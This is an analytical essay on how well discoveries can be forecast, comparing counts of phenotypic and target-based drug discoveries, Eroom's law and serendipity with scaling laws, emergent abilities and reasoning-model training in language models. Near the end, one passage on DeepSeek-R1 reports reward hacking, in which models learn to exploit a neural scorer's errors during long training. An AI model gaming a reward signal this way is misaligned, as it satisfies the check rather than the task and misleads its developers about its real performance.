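In 2011, David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 and judged 75 to be first-in-class. Of the 50 that were small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from target-based work. Drug companies had spent much of the previous two decades moving towards target-based work, and Vincent and colleagues credit this finding with a major revival of phenotypic research. Three years later, Jörg Eder and two colleagues extended the period to 2013 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

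Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, went back much further, reviewing about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues instead asked how often an accident helped.

| Count | Drugs covered | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony (2011) | 50 first-in-class small molecules, approved 1999–2008 | Phenotypic: any discovery made without a chosen target | 28 phenotypic, 17 target-based, 5 other |
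| Eder and colleagues (2014) | 113 first-in-class drugs including biologics, approved 1999–2013 | Phenotypic: only large screens, mostly of randomly chosen compounds | 78 target-based, 8 phenotypic, 25 from compounds with known effects, 2 other |
| Sadri (2023) | All approved small-molecule drugs | Target-based: discovered through a test on a chosen target | 9.4% target-based |
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues (2012) | 1,437 approved small-molecule drugs | Serendipitous: three books and one article report a lucky event | 84 drugs (5.8%), or 347 (24.1%) with their derivatives |

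The abstract of Eder's article gives 78 target-based drugs and 33 others, which add up to 111 instead of 113. The missing two are aminolevulinic acid, used in a light-activated treatment, and lucinactant, which eases breathing by lowering surface tension in the lungs. Eder and colleagues classified both as "other" and left them out of their percentages. Including them lowers the target-based share from 70% to 69%.

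Eder and both co-authors worked for the drug company Novartis. According to Shanley, in *Phenotypic Screens Rise in Popularity*, Swinney ran the Institute for Rare and Neglected Diseases Drug Discovery, and Anthony was then at Roche. These jobs gave them no clear reason to prefer either answer, since Novartis greatly increased its share of phenotypic screens between 2011 and 2015. Swinney later had more of a stake in the answer. When he defended his count in Swinney and Lee (2020), *Recent advances in phenotypic drug discovery*, he was a consultant, and his co-author belonged to PDD4Patients, a company whose name includes the initials of phenotypic drug discovery. But the approvals are public, so anyone can classify them again.

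### Why the counts disagree

How biologics are classified affects the count more than any other single choice. Swinney and Anthony put their 25 first-in-class biologics in a separate category. Eder and colleagues counted all but one of theirs as target-based, because choosing a protein and making an antibody against it follows the same logic as choosing a protein and looking for a pill. Counting Swinney and Anthony's biologics as target-based too changes their count from 28 phenotypic and 17 target-based drugs to 28 and 42. The choice matters even more for recent drugs, because only 138 of the 238 that the FDA approved between 2021 and 2025 were small molecules.

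Even without biologics, Eder and colleagues counted more drugs found with a target than without one, by 45 small molecules to 32. Their result differs from Swinney and Anthony's partly because it covers five more years, which added 46 first-in-class drugs to the 67 they found in the previous ten. But the two teams also classified the earlier drugs differently. If they had agreed, only four of the small molecules found without a target would have been approved from 2009 to 2013, and Eder and colleagues name at least seven. The teams also disagreed about which drugs were first in their class, since Swinney and Anthony found 75 in the years where Eder and colleagues found 67.

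Swinney and Anthony counted 28 phenotypic discoveries and Eder and colleagues counted eight, mostly because they defined the term differently. Eder and colleagues reserved "phenotypic screening" for tests on large numbers of compounds, mostly picked at random. They found another 25 drugs that researchers had developed without a target, but from a compound whose effects they partly knew, such as the active ingredient of a medicinal plant. Swinney and Anthony had counted drugs like these as phenotypic. Swinney and Lee object that Eder's definition reduces the approach to random screening, when its purpose is to use experiments to get past gaps in knowledge of a mechanism.

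The broad definition is better for measuring how often people found drugs without a theory of how they would work, and the narrow one for measuring what large blind screens produce. Those screens yielded only eight drugs. Three fight infections, and four kill cells or stop them multiplying, which are easy effects to see in a dish.

Even with an agreed definition, some drugs are hard to classify. Researchers found ivacaftor, a treatment for cystic fibrosis, by testing compounds on cells with the faulty protein that causes the disease and looking for ones that made the protein work better. Vincent and colleagues count it as a phenotypic success. Eder and colleagues include it in their 113 drugs but not among the eight from phenotypic screening, presumably because researchers knew which protein they wanted to fix.

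Researchers often had a theory about which protein a drug should act on, but they rarely had one they could use to design the molecule. Of Eder's 45 target-based small molecules, 21 began with a screen of some kind, 18 with a compound related to one already known to act on the target or a similar one, and six with rational design. Adding the drugs found without a target gives 77 small molecules with known starting points, of which 43 began with a known compound, 28 with a screen and six with rational design.

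Sadri's 9.4% is low partly because it covers all approved small molecules, including many from before the tools for target-based work existed. Most of those tools matured between 1985 and 2000. But the longer period can't be the whole explanation. Swinney and Anthony found 100 target-based small molecules (17 first-in-class drugs and 83 followers) in ten years of approvals. If Sadri's total is close to the 1,437 small-molecule drugs that Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues used, 9.4% is about 135, only 35 more than Swinney and Anthony found. Sadri's sample runs to the end of 2020, according to Forbes's *Targeted drug discovery*, a summary on a chemical supplier's website. The twelve years after 2008 almost certainly produced far more than 35 further drugs of this kind. Sadri probably used a stricter definition of target-based discovery, and may have excluded drugs that chemists developed from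 an older compound.

Sadri also argues that even the drugs in that 9.4% owe their benefits partly to unplanned effects on other molecules. That may well be true, but it doesn't change how people found the drugs.

### Three drugs under each definition

Imatinib, sirolimus and nitisinone were first-in-class drugs approved between 1999 and 2002, so they fall within the period of every count. The table classifies each one. The Sadri column applies the published definition because the review's own label for each drug is uncertain.

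| Drug | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues | Sadri | Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imatinib (leukaemia) | Target-based | Target-based | Target-based, loosely | Serendipitous |
| Sirolimus (suppresses the immune system) | Phenotypic | Phenotypic | Not target-based | Serendipitous |
| Nitisinone (a rare inherited disease) | Phenotypic | From a known compound | Not target-based | Not listed |

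Imatinib is only loosely target-based, since its starting compound came from a screen against a different enzyme. Swinney and Lee add that knowing the target was not enough, because the team still needed tests in cells to find which compounds worked. They make the same point about olaparib, a cancer drug, and maraviroc, an HIV drug. "Target-based" is still a fair label for imatinib, but "serendipitous" is much harder to defend. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues took that label from a single book and put imatinib among the drugs that turned out to help with conditions other than the intended one. Doctors later used it for other cancers, but its success in leukaemia was what Druker and Lydon were hoping for.

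Researchers found sirolimus by testing natural extracts and first knew it as an antifungal. Its effect on the immune system emerged only in later studies. The drug was both a product of planned screening and a surprise, so the labels in its row don't contradict each other. Similarly, fingolimod, another of Eder's eight, was derived from a natural compound whose original activity was unrelated to the drug's eventual use.

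Nitisinone belongs to a family of compounds that chemists developed as weedkillers in the 1970s. When toxicologists worked out what nitisinone did in the body, they realised that it might treat hereditary tyrosinaemia type 1, a disorder in which the body cannot properly break down an amino acid. Clinical development began in 1989 and the FDA approved the drug in 2002. Its discovery was a clearer surprise than imatinib's, yet nitisinone is not on the list of serendipitous drugs.

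### Lags of twenty and twenty-five years

Eder and colleagues also measured how long the 113 drugs took to reach FDA approval, counting from the first publication of the target, the treatment concept or the family of compounds. The median was 22 years overall, 20 for target-based drugs and 25 for the rest.

Both figures depend on where the count begins. Researchers first saw in 1945 that tumours make blood vessels grow. For bevacizumab, a cancer drug that acts on this process, Eder and colleagues started counting in 1983, when others purified the protein responsible. The lag to its approval in 2004 is therefore 21 years instead of 59. For imatinib they started with the discovery of the fused protein in 1985, which gives 16 years, compared with 41 from the discovery of the short chromosome. Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, is based on a plant compound that scientists had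 known since 1912 to act like nicotine. The drug reached the market 94 years later, in 2006, but for most of that time no one was trying to turn the compound into a medicine.

The five-year difference between the medians is weak evidence that working from a target is faster. Of the 33 drugs found without a target, 29 originated before 1985. Because the list covers only approvals from 1999 onwards, each of those 29 must have taken at least 14 years, and any quicker ones had already been approved. Many target-based projects began after 1985, and the list leaves out the slower ones that were still unfinished in 2013.

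This effect can be large. Suppose every project takes 10, 20 or 30 years, with equal chances, whatever method it uses. A count of drugs approved between 1999 and 2013 would then include only the 30-year projects from those begun in 1975, and only the 10- and 20-year projects from those begun in 1990. The 1975 projects would seem to take 30 years on average and the 1990 projects 15, although there is no real difference between them.

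Eder and colleagues found an even larger gap in the time from patent publication to approval, which had a median of eight years for target-based drugs and 16 for the others. Counting from the patent avoids the problem of deciding when an idea began, and the gap may reflect a real advantage, such as easier development when people know the mechanism. But the same selection of slow old projects and fast new ones also affects this comparison.

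The safest conclusion is that first-in-class drugs approved in this period usually grew out of something that had been public for about two decades. This is much less useful to a forecaster than 20 years' warning, because Eder and colleagues started with successful drugs and traced them backwards. They did not count the targets and compounds that were published in the same years but came to nothing. Someone reading the journals in 1985 would have seen those alongside the ones that led to drugs.

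### Hit rates need the failures

Because these counts leave out failures, they also can't show which method works better. Eder counted 78 target-based drugs and 33 others, but no public record shows how many projects of each kind companies ran. If they ran about 2.4 target-based projects for each project without a target, the two approaches were equally productive. If they ran five, the approach without a target was about twice as productive per project.

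The lag between a drug's origins and its approval undermines Swinney and Anthony's argument that the phenotypic lead was all the more impressive because the industry was concentrating on targets at the time. The median lag was 22 years, so a typical drug approved in 2004 originated around 1982, before the tools for target-based discovery were widely available. The relevant effort is therefore what the industry was doing in the early 1980s rather than when the drugs were approved.

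Target-based work produced 83 of the 164 followers in the count and phenotypic screening produced 30, whereas phenotypic screening was ahead among first-in-class small molecules. This is probably because followers, like zasocitinib, act on a target already known from an earlier drug to matter in patients.

Failures are better recorded once a drug enters human trials. The FDA's guide implies that 6–7% of drugs that start Phase 1 reach the market. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says around 90% of drugs fail in people, while Forbes gives a success rate of about 13%. Swinney and Lee cite success rates of 32.4–48.6% from Phase 2 to Phase 3 and 50–59% from Phase 3 to approval. Multiplying these by the FDA's 70% for Phase 1 gives an overall rate of 11–20%, well above the 6–7% implied by the FDA's guide.

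A range from one in 15 to one in five is wide but still useful. It implies that most drugs that enter trials will fail, but that a success should not be astonishing. A company with ten independent candidates has about a 50% chance of at least one approval at the bottom of the range and about a 90% chance at the top. None of these figures separates drugs by how people found them.

### A sixty-year trend and its end

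In 2012 Scannell and three colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Scannell named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips. At that rate, the cost of each new drug rose roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

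Over the same period, researchers became far better at reading DNA, determining protein structures and designing molecules by computer. A forecaster who followed these tools would have expected drugs to become cheaper to develop. Profits also showed little sign of a problem. Scannell says that returns on drug research were very good from at least the 1960s until around 2000, because they also depend on prices and market size.

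Lubroth sets out the four causes Scannell proposed. A new drug has to beat a growing stock of older ones, many of them cheap. Regulators accept less risk than they once did, which Scannell now thinks reflects society's wishes more than their own. Companies got used to answering problems with more money and staff. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's odds of working in patients, an error Scannell connects with their tests' poor predictive validity. These explanations are plausible but hard to separate, because all four developed over the same decades.

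Lubroth describes success rates in clinical trials as flat for fifty years, so the rise in cost did not come mainly from a higher failure rate. If the chance of success stayed the same while the cost of a success rose a hundredfold, companies must have been spending about a hundred times as much for each drug they put into trials, including the earlier research and the trials themselves. Better laboratory tools could have raised the success rate in patients, but it did not rise over that period.

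Since about 2010, the number of drugs per billion dollars has stayed roughly level. Someone who extended the old trend from 2010 to 2026 would have predicted that the cost of a new drug would more than triple. That forecast would have been wrong, even though it was based on sixty years of data and a good exponential fit. Scannell cautiously says that things have stopped getting worse but have not clearly got better. He has an interest in the subject, because he ran a consultancy on the validity of disease models and later co-founded a drug company, but the flat trend does not obviously benefit him.

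### How often drugs are surprises

Of the four counts, only the one by Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues deals directly with accidents. Of their 84 serendipitous drugs, 31 involved an event in the laboratory and 53 turned out to help patients with a condition other than the intended one. Those 53, which make up 3.7% of the 1,437 drugs, come closest to surprises, meaning uses that nobody was seeking.

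The much larger figure of 24.1% includes 263 chemical derivatives, of which 21 come from penicillin and 20 from chlordiazepoxide. Chemists made most of these derivatives on purpose by following up accidental discoveries, so a forecaster would have had good reason to expect them. The figure gives some idea of how much of modern medicine descends from lucky events, but it greatly overstates how often such events happen. It also contains at least one error, because dicoumarol appears both as an original discovery and, under another spelling, as a derivative of warfarin.

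The smaller figure, however, understates how often a breakthrough is a surprise, because most approved drugs are not breakthroughs. In Swinney and Anthony's sample, 75 of 259 drugs (29%) were first-in-class. Applying that share to the 1,437 drugs gives about 416 first-in-class drugs. If all 84 serendipitous drugs were among them, accidents helped with about 20% of breakthroughs, and unexpected uses in patients accounted for about 13%. These figures are rough because the share of first-in-class drugs was probably different in earlier decades and some of the 84 were not first-in-class.

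The rate also varies a good deal between fields. Drugs that act on the brain and nerves make up 17 of the 53 unexpected uses, which fits the history of psychiatry. Of the 88 cancer drugs in use, 13 were found by serendipity, or 31 if their derivatives are included. A forecaster who applied a single rate to all of medicine would have guessed too low for depression drugs in 1955 and probably too high for a new blood-pressure pill that copied an existing mechanism.

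The count's method is weak because it treats a drug as an ordinary discovery unless one of the three books or the article describes it as lucky, which is why nitisinone was left out. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues argue, much as Yaqub does, that researchers underreport luck, and they are probably right that many accidents are missing. But one of the books is called *Happy Accidents*, and authors who collect such stories have reason to make a discovery sound luckier than it was. Imatinib, haloperidol and chlordiazepoxide are all doubtful entries.

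A count of unexpected benefits leaves out those that nobody has noticed. A benefit is recorded only if patients take the drug for long enough, the effect is large enough to see, and someone thinks it worth reporting. Vincent and colleagues point out that the well-known second uses of drugs such as Viagra and minoxidil were found through chance observations in patients, while planned screens of existing medicines had not led to an approved new use by 2022. Perhaps few useful effects remain to be found, but it is at least as likely that tests on cells miss the kind of effect that a patient mentions to a doctor. A count made in 1999 would have listed ketamine as an ordinary anaesthetic, because the first pilot study of it in depressed patients came a year later.

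## Pretrained language models: smooth error curves and abrupt skills

Pretraining a language model resembles a drug screen in that nobody specifies beforehand what useful things the process should produce. Before training, developers can accurately predict how well the finished model will guess the next fragment of text, but it is much harder to predict from this what the model will be able to do.

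### A curve for the average error

Developers measure a model's guesses by its loss, and a lower loss is better. For each fragment in a sample of text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct fragment. The loss is the average of these values. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.3.

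A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the loss to a model's size, data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it). For compute, the usual form is

$$L(C) = L_0 + aC^{-b}.$$

Here $C$ is the training compute and $L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with it. $L_0$ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The constant $a$ sets how far the curve lies above $L_0$, and $b$ sets how quickly it falls. Developers estimate $L_0$, $a$ and $b$ by fitting the curve to the losses of several small models. If $b$ were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the remaining gap between the loss and $L_0$, and halving the gap would take about a million times as much compute.

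The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says that this kind of relationship has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. It also warns that scaling laws describe patterns in past data and may fail beyond it. Eroom's law stopped holding after fitting the data well for sixty years.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a demanding test of such a curve. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI had fitted the curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

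OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Leaving out the hardest problems is a more serious limitation than that error, because nobody can extrapolate a success rate unless small models sometimes succeed. Small models almost never solve the hardest problems, which are the kind people usually have in mind when they worry about a new ability.

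One trend reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds even when the result suggests the opposite. For example, risking $100 for a 10% chance of winning $20 is a bad bet, even if the person happens to win. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees examples in which the results always agree with the odds, so the examples are correct but misleading. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, and a forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did far better.

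### Skills that appeared with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. The score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10²³ operations. The threshold therefore depends on how developers build and train a model as well as on the skill.

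Forecasts about what a model needs to gain a skill can be wrong, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example first. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute, so a new design wasn't necessary.

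Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). That number alone does not give a surprise frequency, which also requires a matching count of abilities that improved smoothly. Developers also rarely aim pretraining at a particular ability, so almost everything a model learns would count as a surprise under the definition used for drugs.

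### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the models had been improving gradually and that the scoring rules made the improvement look sudden. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that under such a rule a sum that is off by one digit scores no better than one off by a billion digits.

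Suppose a task has $n$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole task right with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 50 | Full success, 5 steps | Full success, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 95% | 60.5% |

Increasing accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of getting every step of the 50-step task right from 0.5% to 60.5%, although the average number of correct steps rises by only 4.5. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model whose true success rate is 0.5% has about a 60% chance of scoring zero, and its developers might conclude that it could not do the task at all.

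Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict rule but used many more problems, they found that even the smaller models did better than chance. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score, though they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

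Wei and colleagues identified emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice answers. This figure would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of all BIG-Bench tests that use those rules. The experiments that rescored the same answers in a different way are more convincing.

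Wei and colleagues had already considered this possibility. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to correct answers rose steadily as model size increased, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they noted that this trend did not show at what size the scores would rise.

### When the jump is real

A jump in how often a model completes a whole task matters to someone who needs the whole task done, even if the model improved gradually at each step. A program with one bad line may be useless, and an intruder who completes 49 of 50 steps in an attack has not got in. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) argues that for many practical and policy questions, the outcome that matters may itself be all or nothing.

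Forecasters can still use Schaeffer's reply to decide what to measure. If a model's error per step halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, its success on all 50 steps of a task rises from 0.5% to 8% to 28%, and the next generation should reach 53%. Someone who tracked the errors could predict this rise. But a small mistake in forecasting accuracy per step leads to a large mistake in forecasting full success. If accuracy per step is 98% instead of 99%, full success is 36% instead of 60.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that real steps are not independent. A model that corrects its own mistakes may do better than the formula predicts, while a single step that it can never complete will keep full success at zero, however high its average accuracy.

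Scoring rules explain many of the reported jumps, but some jumps remain even under a score that can rise gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models over the course of training, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and another exam, C-Eval. It measured both the number of correct answers and the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Both measures improved only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also found jumps under a gradual score on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

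### The same skill at different times

A jump can be real if the skill depends on a mechanism that a network acquires quite suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small public models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used ten training runs per size, started from different random numbers, and looked for when each model became able to continue a repeated sequence.

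In the smaller models, some runs acquired the skill early, some late and some never. All ten runs acquired it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention patterns, which control which earlier fragments a model uses for its next prediction. When the researchers copied patterns from just after the jump into a model from just before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the patterns caused the jump.

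Such an event can leave the average loss almost unchanged. Suppose a skill matters for one fragment in 10,000, and acquiring it raises the probability the model gives the correct fragment from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.00045. The loss can therefore fall smoothly even when individual skills improve erratically, as with national productivity and its parts in Kortum's model.

The variation between runs is discouraging for forecasters because researchers can average over ten runs of a tiny model, but a company usually trains its largest model only once. However, continuing a repeated sequence is a very simple skill, and the tiny models are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Nobody has shown that when a large model learns a complex skill depends as much on chance.

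### Predicting a skill before it appears

Snell and colleagues asked whether anyone could predict a skill using only models that did not yet have it. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They noticed that fine-tuned models acquired a skill at a higher loss, and therefore at a weaker stage, than models that merely saw a few examples in their instructions. The more examples the fine-tuning used, the earlier the skill appeared. They fitted this shift with the curve

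$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c,$$

where $D$ is the number of examples, $E(D)$ is the loss at which the skill appears, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants. Reducing $D$ to the handful of examples that a user would normally provide gives a forecast for the ordinary model.

They fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the later versions to see how early they could have made the forecast.

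| Test | Subject | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A fourfold lead in compute gives little warning. Bengio and colleagues give a growth rate for training compute equivalent to about 3.7 times a year, so compute quadruples in roughly a year. Better methods also cut the compute needed to reach the same loss, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate they cite. With both trends combined, a fourfold lead lasts about seven months, and the lead on CommonsenseQA lasts about three.

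Snell and colleagues say their results fall far short of OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, which concerned problems that small models could already sometimes solve. They also tried a harder case, a difficult coding test on which Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the skill would appear at around 325 billion parameters, but they had no larger model of the same kind to check this against.

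### How often benchmark scores follow a curve

Where small models already show some ability, a forecaster can try fitting a curve directly to test scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, varied too much to interpret, showed no trend, or fell as models improved.

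The shape of a curve also depended on how researchers ran the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one group's experiments but changed direction in another group's, which used fewer answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. The 39% comes from one set of experiments, so other experiments could give a very different share.

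*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a curve that can be fitted directly to training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. This is compatible with the 39% figure if its benchmarks followed more predictable trends or its models were more alike. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques might overcome the difficulties they found.

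*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network trained on the records of public models to predict how scores tend to develop. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tests with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on model families outside its training data. This is a clear improvement for planning, but it doesn't show that the network can predict jumps, because the average error can be small even if the forecast is far off on the one test where a score leaps.

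Researchers disagree about how well loss predicts a model's capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that models with equal perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, gain the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently. The first claim probably holds best for models with similar training data, since Lourie and colleagues found that different data could give different scores at the same loss. Even then, knowing that two models will have the same capabilities doesn't help predict what the first one will be able to do.

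### A warning during training

Another study, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, July 2026), tries to forecast a skill within a single training run. The skill is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that induction requires at least two parts of a network working together. One part links each fragment of text to the one before it, and the other uses those links to find what followed the current fragment when it last appeared. The first part forms earlier, so Howe used it as a warning that induction would follow.

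Howe trained 30 networks with only two layers each, identical except for their random starting points. The skill appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe then fixed a 300-step forecast window and tested it on 20 new networks, half with a different width and half trained on a different artificial language. The skill appeared within the window in 19 of them.

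The alarm's lead over the skill was not always fixed. It more than doubled when Howe halved the speed at which the networks learned. But the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the skill, and a forecast based on that proportion was right for all five networks in a further test.

To count false alarms, Howe also trained networks that were blocked from acquiring the skill, either by training text with no repeated patterns or by having too few layers. The simple alarm did not go off in these. But in an artificial language where the first part of the mechanism was useful for another reason, it went off in all ten networks that could not acquire the skill. A combined rule, which also required early signs of the behaviour itself, gave no false alarms in those ten or in any of the 33 blocked networks. Zero in 33 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 9%.

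Howe did not test the method at frontier scale. The work ran on a single graphics card, and the largest public models in the study had about a billion parameters. In seven series of public models, the first part of the mechanism formed before the skill. But the five Pythia series among them all acquired the skill at the same point in training, and each setup had only one run, so Howe could not use them to show whether the alarm predicts differences between runs. Howe says the method is not established for use on frontier models, partly because most worrying capabilities have no known precursor.

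### Four forecasts for pretraining

The prospects for a forecast depend on whether smaller models already show some trace of the skill.

| Forecast | Loss | Skill that small models sometimes show | Skill that no small model shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | Reliable within the tested range | Usually possible | Possible for some known tasks, using fine-tuning |
| When | Reliable in compute, less so in calendar time | Possible for some tests | Up to about four times the compute ahead |
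| How large | Very accurate for GPT-4 | Good for most of HumanEval, poor for many other tests | Not reliable |
| Which | Not applicable | Already known | No method |

Even the best of these curves predicts only how well a model will perform with a given amount of compute. It doesn't predict when a company will buy that much compute or how much its methods will have improved by then. A forecaster who extended the pretraining trend would also have missed the faster progress that followed the introduction of reasoning models.

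The size of an improvement in loss is also a poor guide to its value to customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvement was in line with scaling laws.

Forecasts have been weakest at predicting which skill will appear, because every method starts with a skill that someone has already named. Snell and colleagues needed a set of examples to train on, and Howe needed to know which part of the network would form first.

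## Reasoning models: a new training method changes the trend

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is a by-product, but developers had set out to improve reasoning. Since then, the best scores on a broad index of AI ability have risen about twice as fast as before.

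### From a prompt to a training method

A language model that writes down intermediate results can use them later in its answer, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. In 2022 researchers found that existing models gave better answers to complex problems if the instructions included a few worked examples, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step." Developers then trained models on worked solutions, which helped further. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that people have to write these solutions, and that a model trained to imitate them is unlikely to find a better method.

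Reinforcement learning needs only problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so DeepSeek's paper gives a much clearer view of the method. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and had it write 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate, labelled places. No reward depended on how the model reasoned. The training procedure then compared each attempt's reward, $r_i$, with the rewards of the whole group:

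$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

The procedure adjusts the model to make an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose every attempt has the right format and four of the 16 are correct. Then $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one attempt is correct, its $A_i$ is nearly 4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

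The model's 16 attempts at each problem are in effect a small screen of 16 candidates. If the model solves a problem 15% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 1.6%. The method therefore works best on skills the model already has but can't use reliably.

Trial and error also needs a good test. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score answers to the reasoning problems, because in long training runs models learn to exploit the network's scoring errors, which researchers call reward hacking. Drug screens have a similar weakness. When a test makes large errors, screening more compounds mainly produces more false positives. DeepSeek did use neural networks to score qualities such as helpfulness, which no simple program can check, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training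 steps.

### What DeepSeek planned and what it found

DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason by this method alone. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work, revisited mistakes and tried other approaches. These habits help most on long problems, where one uncorrected mistake can make the final answer wrong.

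DeepSeek's researchers skipped the usual training on human solutions for R1-Zero because they suspected it would limit what the model tried, but they did not plan the specific behaviors that emerged. At one point the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work, which the researchers describe as an "aha moment" for themselves as well as the model. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. Adding a reward for sticking to one language lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the results easier to read.

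One of the jumps in R1-Zero's performance happened because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps. Accuracy and answer length both rose sharply. An outsider who saw only the scores might have attributed the jump to a sudden discovery by the model.

R1 was not a surprise by the definition used for drugs, because DeepSeek got the effect it was seeking. The same was true of imatinib, for which researchers chose the target and the tests and then searched for a molecule. But DeepSeek wrote its account after the method had worked, and four months after o1 had shown that a model could learn to reason in this way. The account is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the result in 2022.

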